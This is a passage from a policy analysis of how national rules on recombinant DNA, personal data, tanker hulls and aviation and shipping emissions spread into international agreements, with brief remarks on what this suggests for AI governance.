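European scientific bodies helped governments choose between the two sets of rules. An EMBO committee compared them and advised countries not to mix them. In October 1976 the European Science Foundation, whose members were mostly national research councils, recommended the British approach, partly because it covered all laboratories. The foundation feared that countries mixing the two would take the weaker parts of each. Many countries did mix them, but the foundation's advice was still influential because its members funded much of the research and ran most of the national advisory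 committees.

Other countries used the NIH guidelines as a template, but this does not show that the guidelines caused them to regulate. Australia's academy of sciences set up a committee in response to the 1974 letter, and Canada circulated draft guidelines before NIH had finished its own. The American and British rules grew out of the pause and the Asilomar meeting. Most of these countries would probably have adopted some rules without NIH's example, but the rules would have differed more.

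### The European directive that became a recommendation

The European Commission thought voluntary rules were not enough. In December 1978 it proposed a directive, a law that binds European Community member states but lets them decide how to carry it out. Laboratories would have had to notify a national authority of all recombinant DNA work. Except for low-risk work, they would also have needed its approval, which could take up to 90 days. The directive would have covered private firms, which rules enforced through research grants could not bind.

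British industry objected that the proposed directive was already out of date and would not bind competitors outside the Community. France and Denmark were also critical, though Britain's trade unions welcomed it. In April 1980 a British minister told the House of Lords that the directive would be too restrictive (Hansard, 1980). Three months later the Commission replaced it with a non-binding recommendation.

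The Commission of the European Communities' *Draft Council Recommendation concerning the registration of recombinant DNA (desoxyribonucleic acid) work* (1980) gives three reasons for the change. Studies in the United States and Europe had not confirmed the suspected risks, nobody had reported an accidental infection anywhere in the world, and European researchers were already following their national committees' advice. The Commission still wanted countries to keep a register of experiments so they could trace any contamination to its source. Member states agreed to this in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Recommendation concerning the registration of work involving recombinant deoxyribonucleic acid (DNA)* (1982). In 1984 the Council of Europe, a separate organization with more members, based its own recommendation on that text.

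By then companies wanted to grow modified microbes in factory tanks and plant modified crops in fields. In 1986 the OECD published non-binding safety principles for both uses in *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*. Its experts said that factories needed only minimal controls for well-understood, low-risk organisms. They recommended that developers of organisms for outdoor use move in steps from the laboratory to the greenhouse and then to small field trials, with a separate safety review for each case. They saw no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant DNA.

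The European Community did adopt a binding law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms* (1990), though by then the early alarm had passed. It did not need to negotiate a new treaty because its founding treaty already allowed it to make laws for its members. No comparable body could make such a law for the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union.

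### Why there was no treaty

Molecular biology was a small profession whose members already worked across borders. John Tooze, for example, was secretary of EMBO and of the main worldwide scientific committee on genetic experiments, and worked for the European Science Foundation's secretariat. NIH gave grants to European laboratories, and it planned to ask journals to have authors describe their containment procedures. A scientist who ignored the guidelines therefore risked losing funding and reputation, even in a country with no law on such experiments. NIH also expected American institutions to follow its guidelines abroad. When the American scientist Martin Cline broke them by treating patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, he lost federal grants.

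Estimates of the risk were also falling. In 1976 NIH had already calculated that if a modified bacterium started at 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural counterpart, its share would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or little more than a week at one generation an hour. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in the following years.

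A treaty with fixed containment levels would have gone out of date quickly. The draft European directive had this problem before governments began to discuss it, because GMAG was about to adopt a different way of assessing risk. The Commission had allowed for a review at least every two years, but national committees could change their advice much faster.

Governments also worried about losing research and industry to countries with laxer rules, and the Netherlands showed that this could happen. Its rules were probably the toughest in the world as late as 1981. For some time, Dutch scientists did nearly all their recombinant DNA work in foreign laboratories or with material that others had prepared abroad. In theory, this should have made the Netherlands want a treaty that bound its neighbours, much as the wish for a level playing field created pressure for an agreement on bribery. But most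 of its neighbours were relaxing their rules, and Dutch industry had more to gain from looser rules at home than from trying to persuade other countries to keep theirs strict.

Governments were willing to make treaties about microbes when a treaty saved companies money. In April 1977, 29 states met in Budapest to negotiate a patent treaty. Inventors often had to deposit a sample of a new microbe in each country where they wanted a patent, and the treaty allowed a single deposit to count in all member countries. A safety treaty would have raised costs for an industry that most governments wanted to attract.

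### Did competition or evidence loosen the rules?

The historian Susan Wright examines the rise and fall of the American and British controls in her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) and in an essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016). She argues that competition for the new biotechnology industry did much to bring down the controls. Firms could invest in whichever country had the lighter rules, so neither government wanted to be stricter than the other. She also criticizes the Asilomar meeting for treating recombinant DNA as a technical issue. This left decisions largely to biomedical researchers, who had a strong interest in continuing the research.

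Russell's survey supports parts of this argument. National rules became more alike over time, but often only because the stricter countries relaxed theirs. Sweden had planned to use the British guidelines, but by 1980 it was using the revised American ones, which were less strict. The Commission was preparing a programme to help Europe catch up with American and Japanese biotechnology while it was considering safety rules. In April 1979 an influential conference on the risks took place at Wye College in England. Only three of the 143 participants were journalists, and prominent scientific critics of the research were absent. According to *Nature*, the view that the risks were negligible "went through on the nod".

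The reply is that the evidence had changed. The Commission's 1980 document says that all the work so far showed that cells carrying recombinant DNA survived less well in natural conditions. It also cites the lack of infections, but this is weaker evidence because the laboratories had been using containment. By 1991, however, many laboratories had worked for years under much lighter rules, and Fredrickson could report that none of the hazards feared at Asilomar had appeared. He was hardly neutral, as the NIH director who had issued the guidelines, but this record is hard to explain if the original fears were sound.

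The evidence seems to justify most of the relaxation for ordinary experiments with K-12. Competition better explains why the strict countries moved towards the lax ones, and why governments hurried while some questions remained open. The Commission admitted in 1980 that nobody had been able to test the long-term effects on the evolution of microbes. Because the evidence and the commercial pressure both favoured looser rules, we cannot tell whether the voluntary system would have survived if the tests had found a serious danger.

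### What the guidelines did not reach

Private companies were the largest gap in the American system. A firm that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines without breaking any federal rule, so NIH had to rely on voluntary compliance. Members of Congress proposed bills to cover everybody, but none passed. Fredrickson thought NIH's advisory committee made a new research regulator unnecessary, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

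Other countries managed to include firms. The French government's agreement with research institutions in effect covered industry, and the Soviet and Czechoslovak rules applied to it too. Britain's duty to notify covered firms, although some feared that describing their work to GMAG would spoil their chances of a patent. A system that depends on research grants works well while public money pays for most research, but weakens as companies pay for more of it.

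The guidelines also dealt only with safety, not with the ethics of changing human heredity or of human cloning. They did not address weapons either, but the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said in 1975 that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons.

### Why the Cartagena Protocol is different

In January 2000 governments did adopt a treaty on genetic engineering, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. It deals mainly with trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. The importing country must be notified and must consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. It has 270 days to decide, and it may refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. Exporters do not need this consent for organisms that will stay in contained facilities such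 as laboratories, which were the main subject of the NIH guidelines.

A laboratory accident would probably harm the lab's workers and neighbours first, so the country hosting the lab has a good reason to regulate it. Exported seeds earn money for the seller's country, but any damage to farms and wildlife falls on the buyer's. Importing countries wanted a legal right to information and to refuse shipments, which they could not get by copying another country's laboratory rules. The United States, the largest grower of genetically modified crops, has not joined the Cartagena Protocol, but its exporters still have to meet the import rules of countries that have.

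## Personal data: from national privacy laws to a European convention

In January 1981 European governments opened a binding treaty on computerized personal data for signature. Like the countries that regulated recombinant DNA, they had already adopted similar rules at home. But several data laws restricted sending records abroad, so governments and companies had a reason to want a treaty.

### The first laws

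In the 1960s public agencies and companies began moving their records from paper to computers, which could search and combine them much faster. People worried that strangers would hold information about them that they could not see or correct. Ilshammar traces the Swedish law to a public debate about computers in that decade.

The West German state of Hesse passed the first general data protection law in October 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in May 1973 (Bing, 1984, *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection*). The Swedish law required anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on people to get permission from a new Data Inspection Board. West Germany passed a federal law in 1977, and France passed its own in 1978. The countries did not yet agree on what to call the subject; the Hessian law was about "data protection", while the French one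 was about "computers and freedoms" (González Fuster, 2014, *The Emergence of Personal Data Protection as a Fundamental Right*).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, was working on the same problem. In 1968 its parliamentary assembly asked whether existing law protected privacy against modern technology, and a study found that it did not. The Council then issued two non-binding resolutions listing principles for electronic data banks, one in 1973 for private companies and one in 1974 for public bodies. By 1980 Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg and Norway also had general laws. The Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) describes all the national laws as consistent with the resolutions.

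Most of the national laws therefore came before the treaty but after the first international advice. The experts drafting the resolutions said in 1972, before Sweden had a law, that a binding agreement should follow once countries had passed their own laws. Europe would probably have agreed a treaty even if no country had restricted data exports, though it might have come later and covered transfers in less detail.

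### Why the laws reached across borders

A Swedish shop could escape Swedish regulation by sending its customer records to a computer centre in a country with no data law, and its customers would lose the right to see and correct their files. Officials called such countries "data havens". To stop this evasion, Sweden required separate permission to export personal data, and other countries adopted their own restrictions.

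These were export controls, but Sweden used them to keep its own law from becoming useless, not to limit what foreign buyers could build.

The restrictions could be expensive for international business. A company with one office in each of ten countries has 90 one-way data routes, since each office can send data to nine others. If every country licensed exports separately, the company might need permission for each route. Banks, travel firms and credit card companies already moved data across borders every day. In *Transborder Data Flow*, Grossman (1982) quotes a Bank of America official, "if we can't move information, we go out of business", but thinks this may oversimplify the problem.

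The Council of Europe's experts considered two solutions. Under the first, a country would forbid any processing of data about another country's residents that would be illegal in that other country. A computer centre in Paris would have had to apply Swedish rules to Swedes and Austrian rules to Austrians. They rejected this because it was impractical and would have given people different rights depending on where they lived. They chose instead a set of principles common to all the parties, which would make most restrictions on exporting data between them unnecessary.

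### Two agreements with similar principles

The OECD, which included the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia as well as European countries, started from the economic problem. In 1978 it told a group of experts to write guidelines to help harmonize national laws. The preamble to the guidelines, reprinted in OECD (2001), says that domestic privacy legislation "may hinder" the movement of data between countries.

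The Council of Europe and the OECD worked closely together, and some people served on both delegations. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted their convention on 17 September 1980, and the OECD adopted its guidelines six days later. The convention is usually called Convention 108, after its number in the Council of Europe's treaty series.

Both texts say that organizations should obtain personal data fairly, keep it accurate, use it only in ways compatible with a stated purpose, and protect it from loss or theft. They also say that people should be able to find out who holds data about them, see the data, and have mistakes corrected.

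| | OECD guidelines (1980) | Convention 108 (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding on states that ratify it |
| Data covered | Any personal data whose use endangers privacy, on paper or in computers | Computer files; states may add paper files |
| Acceptable purposes | Any purpose stated in advance | Stated purposes that are also legitimate |
| Sensitive data | No list | Safeguards for data on race, politics, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions |
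| How states carry it out | Legislation, self-regulation or other means | Binding measures in domestic law |
| Transfers between members | Members should not restrict them if the other country substantially observes the guidelines | Parties may not block them solely to protect privacy, with some exceptions |

The drafters at the Council of Europe and the OECD took their principles largely from national practice, though not from any single law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that the convention's article on data quality closely resembles provisions in earlier national laws, and the OECD's experts identified a similar core of shared principles. Both groups left out many of the procedures in those laws, such as Sweden's requirement for permission to set up a file of personal data.

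Convention 108 limited the national controls on data exports that had made an agreement urgent. A party can still license exports, but it must normally approve transfers to other parties. It can make an exception for data that its own law specially protects, if the receiving country gives that data no equivalent protection, or for data that is only passing through the receiving country on its way to a country outside the convention.

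### Why the United States accepted only the guidelines

The United States was an observer at the convention talks but not a member of the Council of Europe. Non-membership does not fully explain why it stayed out of the convention, because the drafters let other countries join and deliberately left "European" out of the title.

Domestic law was a bigger obstacle. The United States had separate privacy statutes for areas such as credit reports and federal records, but no general law for private companies. Convention 108 would have required binding rules for government and business, and its explanatory report says that voluntary codes alone are not enough. The convention was probably outside what Putnam calls the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win ratification at home, while guidelines that allowed self-regulation were well inside it.

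The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked companies to endorse the guidelines instead of asking Congress for a law. By 1983, 182 large companies and trade associations had done so, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, but their endorsements gave people no new legal right to see their files.

American critics also suspected that Europe was using privacy to protect its computer industry. The United States exported more than $12 billion a year in computer and communications equipment, and its companies sold data processing to customers abroad. Grossman accepted that European concern about privacy was legitimate but also saw "significant nationalistic motives." He objected most to laws that protected data about companies as well as people, as Denmark's and Norway's did, because a firm might use them to inspect a competitor's files.

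Grossman wrote as an advocate of American trade interests, and the Swedish debate about computers had started well before the dispute over data exports. But the suspicion influenced both agreements. Both warn against using privacy as a disguised trade barrier and leave countries free to decide whether to protect data about companies.

### How the convention changed British law

Britain had studied the problem for a decade without legislating. The Younger Committee reported on privacy in 1972, and the Lindop Committee recommended a data protection authority in 1978. The government introduced a bill in December 1982, and a revised version became the Data Protection Act 1984.

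Ministers linked the bill to trade. The home secretary, William Whitelaw, said that thousands of jobs depended on companies that exchanged data internationally, and that Britain must not give other countries "any excuse for sanctions" (Hansard, 1983). His successor, Leon Brittan, told MPs that ratifying the convention would admit Britain to a "European data protection club" and keep British firms from being at a disadvantage (Hansard, *Data Protection Bill*).

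Few countries had blocked data from going to Britain. When an MP asked which countries were doing so, Whitelaw answered that seven had laws that could allow it, but he knew of only two refusals, both in Sweden in 1974 (Hansard, 1980). Companies were still worried. In a later debate, an MP cited a warning from the commercial director of Lucas Industries, a British manufacturer, that firms would be unable to move data freely unless Britain legislated soon (Hansard, 1982).

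The prospect of new restrictions mattered more than the restrictions already in use, as with the American proposal to extend controls on CFCs. The convention made new restrictions more believable. A Swedish refusal in 1974 was one country's decision, but by 1983 a group of countries had agreed on what adequate protection meant, and Britain did not provide it. Lord Elwyn-Jones, speaking for the Labour opposition, called the convention a "guided missile" aimed at countries that had not legislated (Hansard, 1983). Bing, writing before the act passed, also thought Britain had signed mainly to keep its access to the information market.

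Some of the convention's ideas may have started in Britain. Lord Elton, a minister, said that the bill's eight principles came from the Younger report and formed the basis of the convention (Hansard, 1983). The Council of Europe traces the convention's principles to its own resolutions, but the first of these came a year after the Younger report, so both accounts could be right. The report had not been enough to produce a British law.

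The convention affected both the content and the timing of the law. The government left out paper files, which the convention did not require it to cover. It also chose a single registrar over the larger authority Lindop had wanted, and did not adopt his proposal for binding codes of practice. Critics said the government was doing the minimum needed to ratify. Whitelaw replied that the bill had fewer exemptions for areas such as policing than the convention allowed. The convention probably gave Britain a law sooner than domestic concern alone would have, but a weaker one than its expert committee had recommended.

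### Beyond Europe, and the turn to market access

Countries were slow to ratify the convention at first. Thirteen had signed it by November 1982, but only Sweden had ratified it, and it did not take effect until October 1985. It now has 55 parties, according to Wikipedia's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with Regard to Automatic Processing*. They include every member of the Council of Europe and eight countries outside it: Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay.

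The European Commission had waited for the convention before deciding whether to propose its own law. The European Union eventually adopted a directive in 1995 that generally barred transfers of personal data to non-member countries without "adequate" protection. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps this restriction and also applies directly to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell into its market.

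This market-access pressure influenced the United States, which Convention 108 had not done. American companies needed European data, so their government negotiated arrangements with the EU for transferring it. The EU's highest court struck down the first two, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance, and a third arrangement took effect in 2023. The pressure led the United States to negotiate repeatedly, but not to join a privacy treaty.

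The Council of Europe also updated its convention, adopting an amending protocol in May 2018. The new version, Convention 108+, adds a duty to report data breaches and new rights for people affected by automated decisions. For the first five years, the protocol could take effect only if every party to the original convention ratified it. After that, it needed 38 ratifications. In July 2021, Italy became only the 12th country to ratify (Dissent, *Italy, a 12th ratification for Convention 108+*, 2021). Moldova did not ratify until 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026).

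### Checking rules on something anyone can copy

Governments cannot count personal data the way they could count tonnes of CFCs. Someone can copy a million records in minutes and leave the originals in place, so no inspector could establish how many copies exist.

Convention 108 regulates the person or organization responsible for a file, rather than counting copies of it. It relies heavily on the people whose data is in the file to notice violations. A customer who asks to see her record can find an error that an inspector would have no reason to suspect. National authorities help one another, for example by checking whether a foreign computer centre meets security requirements, but the convention created no international inspectors.

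This works best when an organization admits that it has a file, because people can't ask to see a secret database or a stolen copy they don't know exists. The convention also lets governments make exceptions for state security, public safety, the state's monetary interests and criminal investigations. The British bill exempted national security data completely. The rules were therefore weakest for government agencies that had the power to misuse data and a reason to hide it.

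Like personal data, a trained AI model is easy to copy, so an agreement on AI could similarly put duties on developers instead of counting copies. But the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no file of their own to check, so somebody with access to the developer would have to do the checking.

The countries that wrote Convention 108 also had an unusually easy disagreement to settle, because they had similar laws, shared a human rights treaty and wanted data to keep moving between them. They did not have to persuade a hostile government to accept limits, and the convention left out the United States, the largest supplier of computer services.

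The convention's parties could leave countries out because each party could protect its residents' data by refusing to send it to a country with weak rules. A country that stayed out could not easily free-ride, since it risked losing data its companies wanted. Refusing to send data does not protect against a danger that a foreign country can create by itself, such as a missile built with its own technology.

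## Ships and aircraft: national rules imposed on foreign traffic

Foreign ships and aircraft have to enter a country's territory to do business there, so its government can turn them away if they break its rules. By contrast, a country that restricts data exports can influence foreign companies only from a distance.

On the open sea, a ship normally follows the laws of its flag state, the country where its owner registered it. Owners can choose where to register, and many pick countries with low taxes and light regulation. In a foreign port, however, the ship is in another state's territory, and that state may set conditions for entry. Similarly, under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each state controls its own airspace, and foreign airlines need its permission to run scheduled flights there.

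A national rule can therefore bind foreign operators before any treaty does. Governments disagree mainly about rules that cover activity outside the country that makes them. An inspector can examine a tanker's hull in port, but a charge on a whole flight also covers fuel burned over other countries and the ocean.

### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded in August 1990 with the Oil Pollution Act, which required tankers calling at American ports to have double hulls. A double hull has a gap between the outer shell and the cargo tanks, so a minor grounding can tear the shell without releasing oil.

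The main treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, already existed, and its members amended it in March 1992 through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The amendments required double hulls or an equivalent design on new tankers and a phase-out of old ones. The members later brought the phase-out forward twice.

| | American law, 1990 | MARPOL, 1992 | MARPOL, as revised in 2001 and 2003 |
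|---|---|---|---|
| New tankers | Double hull if ordered after June 1990 | Double hull or approved equivalent if ordered from July 1993 | No change |
| Age limit for existing single-hull tankers | Depends on size; for the largest, 28 years in 1995, falling to 23 by 2000 | Usually 30 years; 25 for the oldest designs unless modified | Replaced by fixed dates for each year of delivery |
| Last date for most single hulls | 2010 | About 2026, when the newest would reach 30 | 2010, though flag states could let some sail longer |
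| Last date for tankers with only a double bottom or double sides | 2015 | Same as single hulls | 2010, with extensions up to the age of 25 |

A large single-hull tanker delivered in 1985 had to stop calling at American ports in 2008, when it turned 23. The 1992 amendment would have let it trade elsewhere until 2015, but the 2003 revision normally moved that deadline to 2010. The revisions reduced the gap between the American and international dates from seven years to two.

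The American and international rules still differed. MARPOL accepted a "mid-deck" design, in which a horizontal deck divides the cargo tanks so that water pressure helps hold the oil in if the bottom tears. American law accepted only double hulls, but let single-hull tankers unload at deepwater terminals and in certain offshore zones until 2015. Tan (2014), writing for a shipping insurer, gives 1 January 2015 as the final American phase-out date.

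The long phase-out also left some old tankers in American waters. gCaptain's *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* reports that the Athos I, which had no double hull, was carrying 13.6 million gallons of heavy crude when it hit a submerged anchor in the Delaware River in 2004. The spill happened 14 years after Congress passed the Act.

### Did the American law cause the treaty change?

There is good evidence that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 helped change tanker design worldwide. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the last chapter of a 1998 study for the National Academies, an expert committee called the Act "a catalyst" for that change. Maritime Reporter (1992) wrote that the American delegation fully supported the principles of the MARPOL amendments because they were the same as those in the Act.

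Even so, the United States kept its own law, which had prompted the amendments, and reserved its position on them because of the technical differences. It did the same with the 2001 revision. According to MarineLink's *U.S. Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (2002), it declared that the revised rule would not bind it without its express approval.

Other countries likely had two reasons to agree. First, a tanker lasts for decades, and few owners would order one that could not call at American ports, so many new ships were going to have double hulls anyway. Second, old tankers were a larger problem because, without a common rule, those too old for the United States could have carried oil to Europe and Asia instead, putting coasts there at risk.

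The rules were expensive. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimated that the largest cost would come from replacing existing tankers with double-hull ships instead of single-hull ones. But a treaty spread this cost across the industry, including to owners who never traded with the United States.

Europe later used the American method. The Erika sank off France in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002. After each accident, the EU moved to bar single-hull tankers from its ports sooner than MARPOL required, and the IMO then brought forward the worldwide phase-out dates. The European deadlines gave other countries a reason to decide quickly, though the accidents alone might have persuaded the IMO to act.

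### Europe's charge on flights

In 2008 the EU decided to include flights to and from Europe in its emissions trading system, which requires companies to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 2012 an airline flying from San Francisco to London would need permits for the whole journey, although most of it was outside Europe. The cost would have been modest at first because the EU planned to give airlines most of their permits free.

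American airlines challenged the rule, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2011. The court reasoned that the rule applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports. Foreign governments replied that Europe had no right to charge for emissions over their territory or the open ocean.

They also threatened to retaliate. China told its airlines not to take part without official permission and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. More than 20 countries, including Russia, India and the United States, met in Moscow in February 2012 and drew up a list of possible countermeasures. Congress passed a law that let the secretary of transportation forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the European Commission announced that it would suspend the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, while keeping it for flights within Europe.

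The suspension gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, time to negotiate a worldwide scheme. In 2016 its members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines in the scheme pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset only emissions above a baseline, which is now 85% of the 2019 level.

If international aviation emitted 100 units in 2019 and 105 now, and CORSIA covered every route, airlines would have to offset 20 units. Under the original European plan, they would have needed permits for all 105. Offsets are also weaker than permits because they do not limit what airlines emit, and some of the cuts that airlines pay for elsewhere might have happened anyway.

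The European rule probably made CORSIA possible. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, governments had asked ICAO to deal with aviation emissions, but ICAO had set no binding limits by the time the EU acted. Owens Thomsen (2026) writes in *Europe and the ETS* that the dispute caused much acrimony but that governments then agreed through ICAO. She is chief economist of IATA, the airlines' trade association, which prefers CORSIA to European charges, so her account also supports IATA's case against reviving those charges.

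In July 2026 the European Commission concluded that CORSIA was still too weak and proposed charging for some departing flights again. From 2029 the charge would cover commercial flights to airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. That includes Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India. The limit leaves out the governments that were most able to retaliate in 2012, though the Commission does not give fear of retaliation as its reason.

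According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. The Commission would review CORSIA again in 2032. If the scheme was working well, Europe would withdraw most of the new charges; otherwise it might extend them to all departing flights. ICAO objected that the proposal would undermine the only global measure and could charge airlines twice. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree to the proposal.

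Agence Europe's *16 CEOs of European airlines oppose extension of ETS to extra-European flights* reports that the airlines wanted the costs of Europe's emissions trading system (ETS) brought into line with CORSIA's. They did not ask for a stronger CORSIA to bind their competitors. They still had a chance of getting Europe to relax its own rules, because the 2012 suspension had shown that it could back down.

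### Europe's charge on ships

In January 2024, the EU extended emissions trading to cargo and passenger ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The charge covers all emissions from voyages between two EU ports and half the emissions from voyages into or out of the EU. maritimes.gr's *EU-ETS review* (2026) describes European ports' complaints about the charge. The ferry association Interferry puts the cost at about €250 per tonne of diesel, according to MarineLink's *Interferry Concerned Over EU Emission Reg Delays* (2026).

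Ships can reduce the charge by stopping just outside Europe. Suppose a container ship burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel between Singapore and Rotterdam. At Interferry's rate, its owner pays for 500 tonnes, or €125,000. If the ship stopped in Morocco and burned 100 tonnes from there to Rotterdam, the owner would pay for 50 tonnes, or €12,500. The EU therefore keeps a list of nearby ports where a container ship's stop to transfer cargo does not count as the start or end of a voyage.

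The IMO was meanwhile preparing worldwide rules. Its members had agreed in 2023, before the European charge began, to aim for net-zero emissions by about 2050. Pacific island states wanted a flat levy on shipping emissions for their own reasons. The European charge was therefore at most one cause of the talks, but it gave shipowners a reason to want a global rule. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, wants any IMO measure to replace regional carbon charges so that ships do not pay twice for the same emissions.

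### The net-zero framework and the American campaign

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee voted 63 to 16 to approve the draft Net-Zero Framework. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* lists the EU, China, India, Brazil and Japan among the supporters and describes the opponents as oil-producing states.

The framework would limit the greenhouse gases a ship emits for each unit of energy it uses, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as using it. The limit would tighten every year. A ship that exceeded it would have to get credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, at rates rising to $380 a tonne for the worst excess. The fund would help developing countries and reward ships that used very clean fuels.

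The committee would have to amend MARPOL to adopt the framework. According to the IMO, an amendment requires two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant part of the treaty. Once adopted, it takes effect automatically after 16 months unless a third of those parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object within the first ten months.

A government that objects to the amendment is not bound by it. But MARPOL requires its parties to treat ships from countries outside the rules no more favourably than their own, so an American ship would still have to comply when it called at a port in a country that had accepted the framework. This helps to explain why the United States tried to defeat the framework instead of staying out.

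Before the October 2025 vote on adopting the emissions framework, the American government threatened countries that supported it. The threats included sanctions on individual officials, extra port fees and possible bans on ships from certain flag states, according to The Maritime Executive. The United States was threatening to use its ports to stop an emissions rule, after earlier using them to spread a rule on tankers.

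Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote (Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell, 2025), and the delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Pressured Nations to Delay a Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2025) attributes the result partly to months of American pressure.

### What has happened since

The framework survived the next full session, in spring 2026, but without enough support for adoption. Schandert (2026), in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, counts 55 countries that spoke in its favour and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it. If all 55 voted yes, 28 votes against would deny them a two-thirds majority.

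The committee met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and approved an outline instead of voting on the framework. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules needed later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He said the April talks would focus on a new text and not return to the 2025 framework.

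According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline starts with one set of emission limits instead of the framework's two, without specifying how strict the limits would be. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Because these investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. The idea came from a group of countries that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

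The outline may not lead to an agreement either. The United States opposes any mandatory carbon price and proposes voluntary rewards, which would also cover liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel (MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026)). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the United States has again threatened sanctions on ships and cargo, and that the members could adopt new rules in October 2027 at the earliest. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

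### When conditions of entry lead to a common rule

The tanker rule spread partly because an owner cannot remove a second hull when the ship leaves American waters. Once an owner has paid for it, a worldwide rule costs them nothing more and makes competitors bear the same cost. But an operator pays Europe's carbon charges only on European routes. Airlines and shipping companies may want one global charge instead of several regional ones, but they have little reason to want it as high as Europe's.

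It also mattered who bore the costs and who benefited. Every coastal country gained from safer tankers, and the costs fell mainly on shipowners scattered across many flags, so no major power had much reason to defend single-hull tankers. Carbon charges, by contrast, threaten oil exporters' sales and raise freight costs for everyone, while their climate benefits are spread across the whole world.

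A government that uses market access to pressure others is likely to get a weaker common rule when those governments can retaliate but could still accept some version of the measure. In aviation, foreign governments objected less to offsets than to the European charge, and Europe preferred offsets to a trade dispute, so both sides could accept CORSIA.

A coalition against the rule is likely when a powerful state objects to the measure itself, not just to another country imposing it. The United States opposes any mandatory carbon price on shipping, whether Europe or the IMO sets it. Europe could offer to withdraw its own charge in return for a global one, but this would appeal mainly to shipowners and governments that already accept carbon pricing. The Commission has promised only to avoid double payments. European shipowners complain that it has not said it will withdraw the charge after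 an IMO deal, according to Clean Shipping International's *ECSA SAYS ETS REVISIONS FAIL TO SUPPORT CLEAN TECHNOLOGIES*.

After the December meeting, T&E's *'Groundhog day' climate talks leave shipping industry adrift* called on willing states to form their own coalition. They could charge ships at their ports without waiting for the IMO. To have much effect, the coalition would need ports that shipping companies could not easily avoid, and its members would have to be ready for American retaliation.

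## Climate: national policies without binding targets for the largest emitters

Almost every country belongs to a climate treaty, and many have passed laws to cut emissions of greenhouse gases (mainly carbon dioxide), which trap heat in the atmosphere. But no treaty in force has ever put a binding limit on the emissions of China, the United States or India, the three largest emitters.

### What the three treaties require

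Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, the convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. All parties must report their emissions and have programmes to limit them. Industrial countries also had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but they were not required to meet this target.

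The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emissions limits for industrial countries only. These countries were supposed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus a 30% penalty in the next period, but it could escape this by refusing a new target or leaving the protocol.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to submit a new national plan every five years with a target of its own choosing, take domestic measures aimed at meeting that target, and report on progress. No party has a legal duty to reach its target, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

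| Treaty | Main duties | Limit on American emissions | Limit on Chinese emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 convention | Report emissions and adopt programmes to limit them | None | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrial countries must stay within fixed limits | 7% below 1990, but the United States never ratified | None |
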